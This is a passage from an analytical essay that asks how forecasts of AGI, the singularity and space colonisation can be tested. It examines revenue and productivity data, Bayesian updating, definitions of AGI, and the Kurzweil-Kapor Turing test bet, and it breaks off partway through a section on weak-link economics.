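# Testing forecasts of artificial general intelligence, the singularity and large-scale space expansion against commercial evidence

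## The forecasts and the commercial evidence they are held against

Since the 1960s, scientists, inventors and company founders have forecast that machines will do most or all of the mental work people do, which is roughly what the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) means. Many of them expect technical or economic growth to then speed itself up beyond all past rates, a period they call the singularity. Others have forecast that thousands or millions of people will settle permanently in space. Many of the forecast dates have not yet arrived, so anyone who wants to judge the forecasts sooner has to look for early signs. Many people look at commercial evidence, meaning the revenue, investment, company valuations, adoption, prices and productivity that come with a new technology.

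In the autumn of 2026 this evidence was mixed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts about AI with what happened over eighteen months. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, had expected the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies were at $100 billion by July. Todd himself had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI systems reached 94% by September. Yet he saw no large effect on GDP or employment. His framing calls for some caution, because he is assessing his own forecast and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Still, believers could correctly cite the revenue, and doubters the lack of a large effect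 on jobs.

Either fact's value as evidence depends on which forecast it is supposed to test. Several of the famous forecasts have changed in the retelling, so the original wording matters.

### Machine intelligence and the singularity

The best-known early date comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which the statistician Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century.

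Nobody built the machine by the date Good forecast, and he was off by decades. His guess about the method was more accurate. He expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. The missed date is also weaker evidence against Good than it looks, because someone who gives an event a 55% chance expects to be wrong 45% of the time.

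In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) predicted in the abstract that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years", or by 2023. People usually repeat this date, but Vinge was more careful in the body of the essay. There he mentioned a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and wrote more specifically that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. On that wording, the forecast was still open in 2026. The event is also broader than AGI, since Vinge would have counted a computer network that "woke up", a person closely joined to a computer, or a biologically improved human brain.

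Vinge also described what the world would look like if he was wrong. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work. Commercial signal processing might be "awesome", but nothing would ever "wake up", and people would probably think of the period as a golden age. Vinge therefore allowed for excellent products without a singularity. He also named a sign that a singularity was approaching, the automation of higher and higher levels of work, which employment data can help test.

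In a 2005 book, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument, which starts from the price of computing. Kurzweil estimated that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. The world would be spending about $1 trillion a year on computing, a billion times that amount, so each year's new machines would add 10²⁶ calculations per second. This was roughly his estimate for all living human brains combined, but he did not think it was enough for the singularity. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so a year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and he called this the singularity. He separately predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell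 it from a person in conversation.

Part of this can be checked against market prices. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in twelve to fifteen years takes thirty doublings, so the computing that a dollar buys would have to double every five or six months throughout. No price series can confirm the estimate of how much computation it takes to upend human society, which AI Impacts calls a guess.

People were extrapolating from commercial data to a date for the singularity before computers existed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams, in the 1900s, took the doubling rate of coal extraction, generalised it to technology and then to thought, and concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams had real figures for coal, but his mistake was to generalise from them to everything else, and 2025 passed without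 the progress he predicted.

### Settling space

O’Neill (1974), in *The Colonization of Space*, proposed rotating cylinders in space, built largely from lunar material, with farmland, weather and gravity like Earth's. The Princeton physicist's timetable put 10,000 people in a first model colony in 1988, 100,000 to 200,000 in a larger one in 1996, up to 2 million in the next in 2002 and up to 20 million in a full-size one in 2008. The timetable's heading gives each of these as the "earliest estimated date", and the article makes the schedule depend on work starting soon, so the forecast looks much worse when quoted without that heading. O’Neill (1976), in *Space Colonies*, put the first 10,000 colonists in orbit by 1990. This version of the plan included a business, in which the colonists would pay off the cost of their home by building solar power stations in orbit to supply the Earth.

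Nobody started the work, so O'Neill's engineering remains largely untested and his dates never became predictions that could fail. The lack of a colony does count against anyone who took 1988 as the year when one *would* exist.

Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, presented his plan for Mars in September 2016. The Planetary Society's *A million people in 40 to 100 years* (2016) took its title from his timescale, and Drake (2017), writing for National Geographic, gave the claim as a million people by the 2060s. The published version of the talk, *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species*, is looser, because Musk counts the 40 to 100 years from the first ship's departure for Mars. He expects to need between 20 and 50 of the launch windows that open every 26 months. The plan also depends on a much lower price. Musk's optimistic estimate for sending one person by traditional methods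 was $10 billion, and he thought a self-sustaining city very likely if a ticket fell to about $200,000, the price of a typical American house.

In January 2025 Musk called the Moon "a distraction", but in February 2026 he put it first. The Independent's *Elon Musk shifts focus to ‘self-growing city’ on the moon* reported that he thought a city there was possible in under ten years and that work on a Mars city would begin in five to seven. NDTV's *Moon Before Mars?* quotes him explaining that SpaceX can learn faster on the Moon because rockets can leave for it every ten days. If the first ship for Mars leaves only when work on the Mars city begins, in 2031 to 2033, Musk's own 40 to 100 years would end between 2071 and 2133, after the 2060s. *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* (Folk, 2026) reports that by July 2026 he hoped to take up to "tens of thousands" of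 people to a Moon base within ten years, a figure he admitted was rather outrageous given that only a dozen or so people have ever been there.

A usable forecast specifies an event, a date and a probability. Some of these forecasts lack at least one of the three, most often the probability.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Confidence or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | A machine far beyond any human intellect | By the end of the twentieth century | "More probable than not" |
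| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any of several routes | 2005 to 2030 | "Surprised" if outside the window |
| Kurzweil | A billionfold expansion of intelligence | 2045 | No probability with the date |
| O’Neill | 10,000 people in a space colony | 1988 at the earliest | Only if work began soon |
| Musk | A million people on Mars | 40 to 100 years after the first ship | "Probably"; needs a far cheaper ticket |
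| Musk in July 2026, as told by Folk | Up to tens of thousands taken to a Moon base | By about 2036 | A hope |

### From company accounts to national accounts

The kinds of commercial evidence differ in how much they depend on expectations about the future. Revenue depends on them least, because customers have already paid for something. For fast-growing companies, the press usually quotes run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue, often a single month's, scaled up to a year. Investment is money that the company and its backers spend because they expect revenue later. A valuation depends on expectations even more, since it is the price investors put on profits that may not exist yet. A valuation is therefore a forecast too, and anyone who cites a high one as proof that a forecast is coming true is partly using one forecast to support another.

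Adoption measures how much people use AI. Most forecasters on one panel expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and according to Todd the actual share was 5.7%. Adoption doesn't measure what people gain from using AI. Productivity, or output per hour of work, measures that gain more directly, and economic growth adds up the gains across a whole country.

Revenue figures arrive within weeks and concern the technology directly, but many products sell well without changing the course of history. Economic growth figures are much closer to what a singularity forecast is about, but they arrive late, after firms have reorganised their work around the new tools. They also mix the effect of the technology with interest rates, wars, harvests and other influences on the economy.

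SpaceX's current business provides little evidence about whether people will ever settle space. A deal in early 2026 valued the company at $1 trillion, The Independent reported, and Musk said that the vast majority of its revenue came from Starlink, its satellite internet service. Subscribers' payments could one day help to fund a city on Mars, but SpaceX could sell just as many subscriptions if nobody ever settled beyond Earth.

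### How far evidence should move a belief

Good was a Bayesian, and Bayesian statistics has a precise way of handling this. One starts with a personal degree of belief and adjusts it as evidence comes in. Gizmodo tells a story of Good, late in life, raising his probability that God exists from zero to 0.1. No evidence can change a probability of exactly zero, so he chose a number that evidence could change.

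How much a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a forecast depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the forecast is right than if it is wrong. Suppose someone gives a forecast a 20% chance, so that it is right in 20 of 100 possible worlds and wrong in 80. Some commercial news then arrives that would appear in 60% of the worlds where the forecast is right and 30% of those where it is wrong, a likelihood ratio of 2. The news would therefore appear in 12 worlds where the forecast is right and 24 where it is wrong. The forecast is right in 12 of these 36 worlds, so its probability rises from 20% to 33%.

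If the news would instead turn up in 60% of the worlds whether the forecast is right or wrong, that leaves 12 worlds where it is right and 48 where it is wrong. The chance that the forecast is right is then 12 out of 60, or 20%, the same as before the news. Even spectacular, entirely true news doesn't change the belief if it is equally likely on both views.

In terms of odds, the rule is new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio. A ratio of 2 turns odds of 1 to 4 into 2 to 4, which is 33% again. Two people can accept the same evidence and still disagree widely, because the same ratio that raises a probability of 20% to 33% raises one of 2% to only about 4%. Fisher and Severini argue that believers and sceptics about AI differ mainly over history and philosophy, including how far ahead anyone can forecast and what shape technological progress takes in the long run. If so, the two groups start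 from very different odds, and one good year of sales will not bring them into agreement.

Revenue, investment and valuation are seldom separate pieces of evidence, so multiplying their ratios can overstate what they show together. Investors look at revenue when they decide what a company is worth, and at the valuation when they decide how much to put in. Someone who counts all three in full may be counting the same customers three times. If each has a ratio of 2, counting all three raises a 20% belief to 67%. In the extreme case, where they amount to a single piece of evidence, the right answer is 33%.

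Fast revenue growth is somewhat more likely if AGI is near than if AI is only a very good software business, so it should raise the probability that AGI is near. Nobody has measured by how much, and a very good software business would grow fast too. Todd argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030 but expected most of the economy to "continue pretty much as normal for a while", and most forecasters also expected no large effects by 2026. Where those who expect AGI soon and those who doubt it both predicted little change in output and employment by 2026, seeing little change has a likelihood ratio close to 1. It would be strong evidence only against a forecast of explosive economic growth by then.

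Revenue can exceed a forecast while other developments fall behind it. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI takeoff, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd cites an estimate that events overall had moved at only 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

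## Turning a forecast into a claim that can be checked

A forecast that gives an event, a date and a probability still can't be checked if people cannot agree on whether the event has happened. "AGI by 2030" has this problem. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. According to Inc. Russia, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% late that year, so he evidently thought it was still to come. Both men follow the field closely, so much of their disagreement is probably about what AGI means.

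Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that forecasts the results of its own grants. To find out how accurate forecasts made ten or more years ahead tend to be, he collected old ones and commissioned a study of them, but he could learn little, for seven reasons. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. Others were precise, but the data to check them was missing or unreliable. Forecasters seldom put a number on their confidence, and they had little incentive to be accurate. There was usually no simple rival method to compare their forecasts with. Hardly any study could show why some forecasters did better than others, and it was unclear whether lessons from one kind of forecasting carry over to another.

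The last two reasons concern whole collections of forecasts, but a forecaster can address most of the others when writing a single forecast by specifying the event, threshold, date, data source, judge and probability in advance.

### Six things to fix in advance

Two old forecasts for the year 2000 show the difference between a clear event and a vague one. One, from 1980, was that the world's population would grow by 55%, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion. The other, from 1964, was that automation would advance from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count as "high-IQ" if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess. If chess is enough, the forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, but people were still arguing in 2026 over whether any machine was intelligent in general.

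The population forecast also has a smaller problem, which is that it gave a single figure instead of a range. The true figure for 2000 was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was a few per cent too high. It was literally false, though most people would call it a good forecast. A range, such as 6.0 to 6.5 billion, would have made clear in advance which results counted as correct.

Ordinary words can also imply a threshold without stating it. Another forecast from 1964 expected a central data store with "wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that, given the growth of the internet, the decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

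Even a forecast that names a test score instead of a term such as "AGI" can be ambiguous, because the score depends on how the test is run. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which an AI has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% through the organisers' standard software and 99.9% through an adapter that keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next. A forecast of "90% on ARC-AGI-3 by September 2026" would therefore have been correct only with the adapter.

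Dates also need to be defined precisely, because "by 2030" can mean before 2030 begins or before it ends. A forecast made at the end of 2026 would have three years to come true under the first reading and four under the second.

The forecaster should also name the publication that will supply the answer, and a substitute in case it stops appearing. One forecast from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 or over by 2000. The study that Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources for the actual figure that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 or over.

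Someone then has to judge whether the forecast came true, preferably someone other than the forecaster. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of today's approach to AI, predicted that OpenAI's GPT-5 would be underwhelming. R&D World quotes his verdict after the release: "it was just okay." GPT-5 did face a considerable backlash in some quarters, but a user who found the model impressive could mark the same prediction wrong, and the word "underwhelming" is too vague to settle which of them was right. A panel of independent judges can decide almost any vague forecast, though Muehlhauser warns that this often costs too much.

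Whether a forecaster's record is good depends on the probabilities they gave. If half of their predictions come true, that is what we would expect if they gave each a 50% chance, but far too few if they gave each 90%. Words such as "likely" are too vague, because people use them for very different probabilities. A simple rival forecast, written down at the same time, shows whether the question was hard, since anyone can correctly predict that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years.

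Setting a date to check a forecast gives the forecaster a reason to be careful. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range forecasting studies had ever gone back to check the forecasts.

With all six fixed, "AGI by 2030" might read as follows:

> Before 1 January 2030, a single AI system working without human help will complete 500 paid computer-based assignments, which a named institute draws at random from a published list of occupations. Reviewers who don't know who did the work will rate the system's work at least as highly as an experienced professional's in at least 450 cases. The institute will publish its verdict by 30 June 2030. If it holds no test, the forecast is void. The forecast's stated probability is 40%.

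This can be checked, but someone would have to pay for 500 assignments twice, and it leaves out all manual work. Making a forecast precise usually has drawbacks like these. Muehlhauser admits that most forecasts at his own organisation were vague, because the things that mattered most to a grant were nearly impossible, or far too expensive, to state exactly. A forecaster can avoid vagueness by choosing something easy to measure, but can then end up with a forecast that doesn't address what people wanted to know.

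### "AGI by 2030" in different words

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Many people use this definition, but the charter doesn't specify how to measure "most". Suppose computer-based jobs make up 40% of all hours worked and 55% of all wages, and AI outperforms people in every one of those jobs and in no others. AI then outperforms people at most work when measured by wages, but at less than half when measured by hours.

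When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Earlier that year he had put himself at "70 to 80%" of the way there. AGI Society found that neither Brockman's statement nor Huang's in the same month included a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, noted that OpenAI did not officially declare AGI. He judged that the public evidence showed a major advance but not superiority at most economically valuable work, so he would not yet count the forecast as met under the charter's wording.

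Huang had given a modest definition of AGI earlier in 2026. On Lex Fridman's podcast he said that AGI had already been achieved, meaning an AI agent that could create an app worth a billion dollars that goes viral for a while and then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Someone who forecast "AGI by 2030" in Huang's sense can therefore cite him as support that the forecast has come true. A careful judge would still ask which agent made which app, and whether "worth a billion dollars" means that somebody paid that much. By September Huang was writing only that "AGI has arrived", so readers could not tell whether he meant an agent that could make such an app or something far more ambitious.

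A definition can also be narrow and still demanding. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies how people work with AI, defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He acknowledges that this leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. After trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, he concluded that it "almost" met this definition but still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

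Companies have had to define AGI more exactly when money depended on it. For years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were due to lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause's wording over time. According to press reports in December 2024, the companies had agreed in 2023 that AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

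People usually shorten this to "AGI means $100 billion in profit", which leaves out the most important words, "ability to generate" and "total". "Ability to generate" suggests that OpenAI need not have earned the money yet, so somebody would have to estimate what its systems could earn. "Total" means profit added up over the years rather than in one year. If the test is money already earned, OpenAI was far from meeting it at the end of 2026. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) relayed a report that the company was on course to burn through $45 billion in cash that year, on revenue of about $35 billion. The threshold is also an odd measure of intelligence, because a company could reach it by selling a merely useful product to many customers, or could build AGI, give it away and never reach it.

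In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). This made sense, because OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration and would no longer decide alone. But the announcement did not name the panel's members or the test they would apply, so the threshold depended on the panellists' judgement. The panel also had nothing to verify unless OpenAI made a declaration first, so a forecast tied to this procedure would have tested OpenAI's willingness to declare AGI as well as the state of its technology.

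The arrangement did not last. Under the terms Microsoft published in April 2026, OpenAI keeps paying it a share of revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The published terms do not mention AGI. Willison reads them as the end of the clause, and so does The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that no panel remains to declare AGI and that OpenAI has no formal duty to say whether it has reached it. A forecast that relied on the contract to determine whether AGI had arrived would have lost its test before the deadline, so forecasts need a different test.

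A forecast can also define AGI using psychologists' tests. In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed comparing AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score. This makes the threshold a number, but the result still depends on how the scores are combined. An AI that matched the adult on nine abilities but had no long-term memory would score 90%. It would count as AGI if the pass mark were an average of 90%, but not if it had to pass every part. The missing memory would matter a good deal to someone who wants to know whether the AI could replace an employee.

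A 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues shows how far wording can move a forecast. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for full automation of labour. They attribute the later date to the need for economic deployment as well as capability. However, both survey questions were about what would be feasible, not what firms would adopt. Since jobs consist of tasks, machines that did every task better than people could also do every job, so the two dates should be close together. Most of the 69-year gap therefore seems to come from respondents reacting differently to the words "task" and "occupation".

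Smaller changes, such as asking about the same milestone in a different way, can also shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, according to Sarma and colleagues. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the answers moved by 13 years for the first milestone and 48 for the second. But better definitions would not remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

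| What "AGI" means in the forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| An agent that can make a short-lived app worth $1 billion | Achieved, in Huang's view |
| As good as most experts at most intellectual computer tasks | "Almost", in Mollick's view |
| Better than people at most economically valuable work | Not shown, in Bauschard's view |
| OpenAI systems able to earn about $100 billion in total profit | No such profits earned; the contract no longer depends on it |
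| A declaration by OpenAI that a panel confirms | No declaration, and no panel left |
| Better than people at every task | Median forecast of 2047 in the 2023 survey |
| Every occupation fully automatable | Median forecast of 2116 in the same survey |

Someone who says "AGI by 2030" without choosing a row can claim success on the first row and switch to the last if challenged. A doubter can treat each achievement as proof that its row was too easy.

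### A carefully written bet

Kurzweil's prediction that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 has a much better criterion than most, because he bet money on it. In 2002 he wagered $20,000 against Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, with the proceeds going to a charity of the winner's choice. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third person with a middle position, or their stand-ins, picks three judges and three human "foils" to compete with one computer. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text message for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The computer and the foils may invent their life stories. Each judge then says whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and ranks the four from least to most human.

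To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three foils. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029, and otherwise Kapor wins. The two men can change the rules only if they find them inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence.

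Even these rules have a gap. Each session consists of at least three trials, but the rules don't explain how to combine them. Suppose that a computer imitates people perfectly, and that each judge, knowing that one of the four candidates is a machine, can only guess which. Each judge then takes the computer for a human with probability 3/4. The chance that at least two of the three judges do so is

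3 × (3/4)² × (1/4) + (3/4)³ = 27/32, or about 84%.

The computer's chance of meeting this first condition falls to 60% if it has to succeed in all three trials, and is over 99% if one success is enough. The committee can settle this when it writes the detailed procedure, but until it does, the same perfect machine could be likely to win or have little better than an even chance.

The bet's strict rules have already proved useful. In 2014 the organisers of another contest declared that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, but Kurzweil did not claim victory, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014). In June 2026, *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported that two language models had convinced people that they were human. That does not settle the bet either, because only a test arranged by the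 Long Now Foundation will count (Mantic, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*). Still, 525 forecasters on the site Metaculus together gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the bet's own test before 2030, which would win Kurzweil the bet (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*).

Kurzweil and Kapor meant their bet to detect human-level intelligence, but by 2026 people disagreed about whether it would. Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) distinguishes those who think language models have passed the Turing test and show signs of intelligence, those who think they have passed but are not intelligent, and those who deny they have passed. If Kurzweil won in 2029, the second group would not accept that as proof of intelligence.

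A loss would be even harder to interpret. A computer could give itself away by answering too fast or knowing too much, and customers have little reason to pay for an AI that hides its abilities and pretends to have a human past. One commenter quoted in Mantic's *AGI When?* accepts that the test is biased against machines, because passing takes much more than intelligence, but argues that Turing intended this so that a pass would leave no room for doubt. That is a good reason to accept a pass as proof, but it also makes failure weak evidence, since a machine as intelligent as a person could still fail. If Kapor wins, Kurzweil's forecast about the Turing test will have been wrong, but AGI could still have arrived by 2029.

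The rules are also dated. They define a human as someone whose intelligence machine intelligence has not enhanced, even by using an external computer. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly everyone with a smartphone. The committee can fix such details, but it would be harder to fix the assumption that conversation is the best sign of general ability, when people now judge AI systems largely by the work they do. In The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed a new "Turing-AGI Test" to determine whether AGI has arrived. Changing tests partway through would be unfair to whoever was winning under the old one, so a forecaster who prefers the new test should make a new forecast.

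### Forecasts without a date

The forecasts "machines will one day do everything that people can do" and "humanity will settle other planets" have no deadline, so a success would prove either one true, but no number of years without success can prove it false. Musk's forecast of a million people on Mars contains numbers but has the same weakness, because its deadline never arrives if no ship leaves. Some doubters claim that "AGI will never happen", which has the opposite problem, because a single machine could refute it but no amount of waiting can confirm it.

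Waiting can still provide evidence about a forecast if the forecaster has even a rough idea of when the event should happen. Suppose one person is sure that AGI will arrive within the next 100 years and thinks every year equally likely, while another is sure that it never will. An observer gives each view a 50% chance. The chance of seeing no AGI in the first 25 years is 75% on the first view and 100% on the second. After 25 years without AGI, the probability of the first view therefore falls from 50% to 43%. If the first person had spread the same confidence over 1,000 years, it would fall only to 49%. The same wait provides less evidence against a forecast that covers a longer period, and none against one that allows any date at all.

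The best defence of forecasts without dates is that they imply intermediate developments that do have dates. Musk's city on Mars requires much cheaper travel there, so decades without a large fall in the price would count against his forecast. Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest that people who expect AGI to take a long time should revise their assumptions if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. These tests are useful because people could otherwise keep moving their predicted date for AGI back indefinitely, though "substantially" would need a defined threshold.

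An intermediate test of this kind works only if people who hold the rival view expect a different result, and if the forecaster agrees to the test beforehand. Otherwise the forecaster can drop the intermediate step and keep the final forecast, as Musk did when he decided to put the Moon first but still forecast a city on Mars.

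## Choosing between capability milestones and economic milestones

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people "should stop training radiologists now", because he expected image-recognition software to make the profession obsolete. Ten years later the American College of Radiology described staff shortages as the profession's biggest challenge. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026) explains that Hinton was wrong because finding abnormalities on a scan is only part of a radiologist's job.

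Hinton forecast that software would learn to read scans and that hospitals would stop needing radiologists. The first claim describes a capability milestone, the first time a system can do a stated thing, whether or not anyone pays for it. The second describes an economic milestone, a stated change in employment, sales or output that a technology brings about. The shortage of radiologists refutes the second claim but is very weak evidence about the first.

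Anyone who forecasts AGI has to choose between a capability milestone and an economic one. The capability milestone is closer to what most people mean by AGI, but a system can reach it without having much effect on the world. People care about AGI mainly for reasons closer to the economic milestone, which can come decades later and depends on many things besides the technology.

### From a laboratory result to national output

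Sarma and colleagues divide the path into three stages: capability, deployment and societal transformation. (Language models drafted most of their report and people checked it, which is a reason to be careful with its figures but matters less for a simple distinction like this.) A finer division helps. Software that finds tumours on chest scans has to work in a laboratory, then work reliably, then get into hospitals, then find somebody to pay for it before it can show up in a country's output, and it can get stuck at any of these steps.

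Reliability is the first obstacle, because an AI that succeeds once in a demonstration may still fail too often for a hospital to use. The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) quotes METR's results for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025. GPT-5 could complete tasks of 2 hours and 17 minutes with a 50% success rate, but tasks of only 26 minutes with an 80% success rate. METR found that both lengths were doubling at about the same pace. The shorter one was about 2.4 doublings behind, so if the lengths double every four months, 80% reliability arrives roughly ten months after 50% for tasks of a given length. Hospitals would want much more than 80%, and the wait for that is harder to estimate.

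Long jobs make the problem worse. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time, if its mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them.

Even reliable software may go unused. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) examined what prevents chatbots from saving workers more time. Apart from the chatbots' own limits, such as having no body, the main obstacles were privacy and employers' proprietary computer systems. A hospital might own excellent software for reading scans but not be allowed to connect it to patients' records. If the law also requires a doctor to check and sign every report, the software can save the doctor time but cannot replace the doctor.

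Concorde overcame these obstacles but failed commercially. The British and French airliner carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But it burned a great deal of fuel, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land. Only 14 aircraft entered airline service, and the two governments never recovered their development costs. A forecaster could therefore have been right to predict supersonic passenger flights by 1980 but wrong to predict that most people would soon cross the Atlantic that way.

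Sales can also fall because a technology succeeds. Suppose hospitals buy a million scan readings a year at $50 each, for a total of $50 million. Software then cuts the price to $2, and hospitals order five times as many readings, so annual sales fall to $10 million. Official figures for real output adjust for falling prices and should show the increase in readings, but sales would be further from a milestone such as $100 million a year.

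GDP leaves out benefits that have no price. If earlier diagnosis gives patients ten more years of life, GDP includes the cost of the treatment but not the value of the years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that gains in health and clean energy could matter more for human well-being than AI's effect on growth. Anyone who judged AI only by GDP would miss much of the value of these gains.

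### Electricity and the productivity J-curve

The longest delay can be between paid use and an effect on national output. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of horsepower in the American economy until 1920.

In 1990, the economic historian Paul David attributed much of this delay to the way factories were built. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through a system of shafts and belts. Owners gained little by replacing the engine with a large electric motor. They gained much more by giving each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. This often required a new building, and few owners wanted to abandon a factory that still worked. Someone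 who looked at productivity in 1900 could have measured it correctly and still been wrong to conclude that electricity was a disappointment, because it was too early for the gains to show.

In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a general version of this delay, which they called the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a major new technology have to retrain staff and redesign work. This is an investment, but official statistics mostly omit the asset it creates. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and ten of them then spend two years reorganising the firm. Output falls to 90 units a year, so measured productivity falls by 10%. Afterwards the 100 workers make 120 units a year. On a graph, productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly forming a J.

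The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI because of a few years of weak productivity, but it can also become an excuse. *Uspeh umetne inteligence še ni uspeh gospodarstva*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, argues that a slow response shows neither that a technology has failed nor that a leap is coming. Weak productivity in the first years fits both views, so the J-curve is testable only if a forecaster says when productivity should start to climb.

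Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that American productivity had grown by roughly 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. He said the economy was moving from investment into a "harvest phase", but that it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a trend.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) disagreed three months later in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*. He cited annualised productivity growth of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, but preferred a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of running people and machines harder. That measure had grown by 0.2% in a year. During the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year. The recent figures can all be correct because they cover different periods and measure different things.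 But a forecast of "productivity growth above 2%" would succeed on Brynjolfsson's figure and fail on both of Frey's, so an economic milestone has to name its data series.

### The arithmetic of weak links

Besides delay, output can disappoint because most products require many different tasks, and speeding up some of them helps less and less if the others stay slow. Economists call the slow tasks weak links. They also call this idea "O-ring theory", after the rubber seals that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, though the rest of the shuttle had worked.

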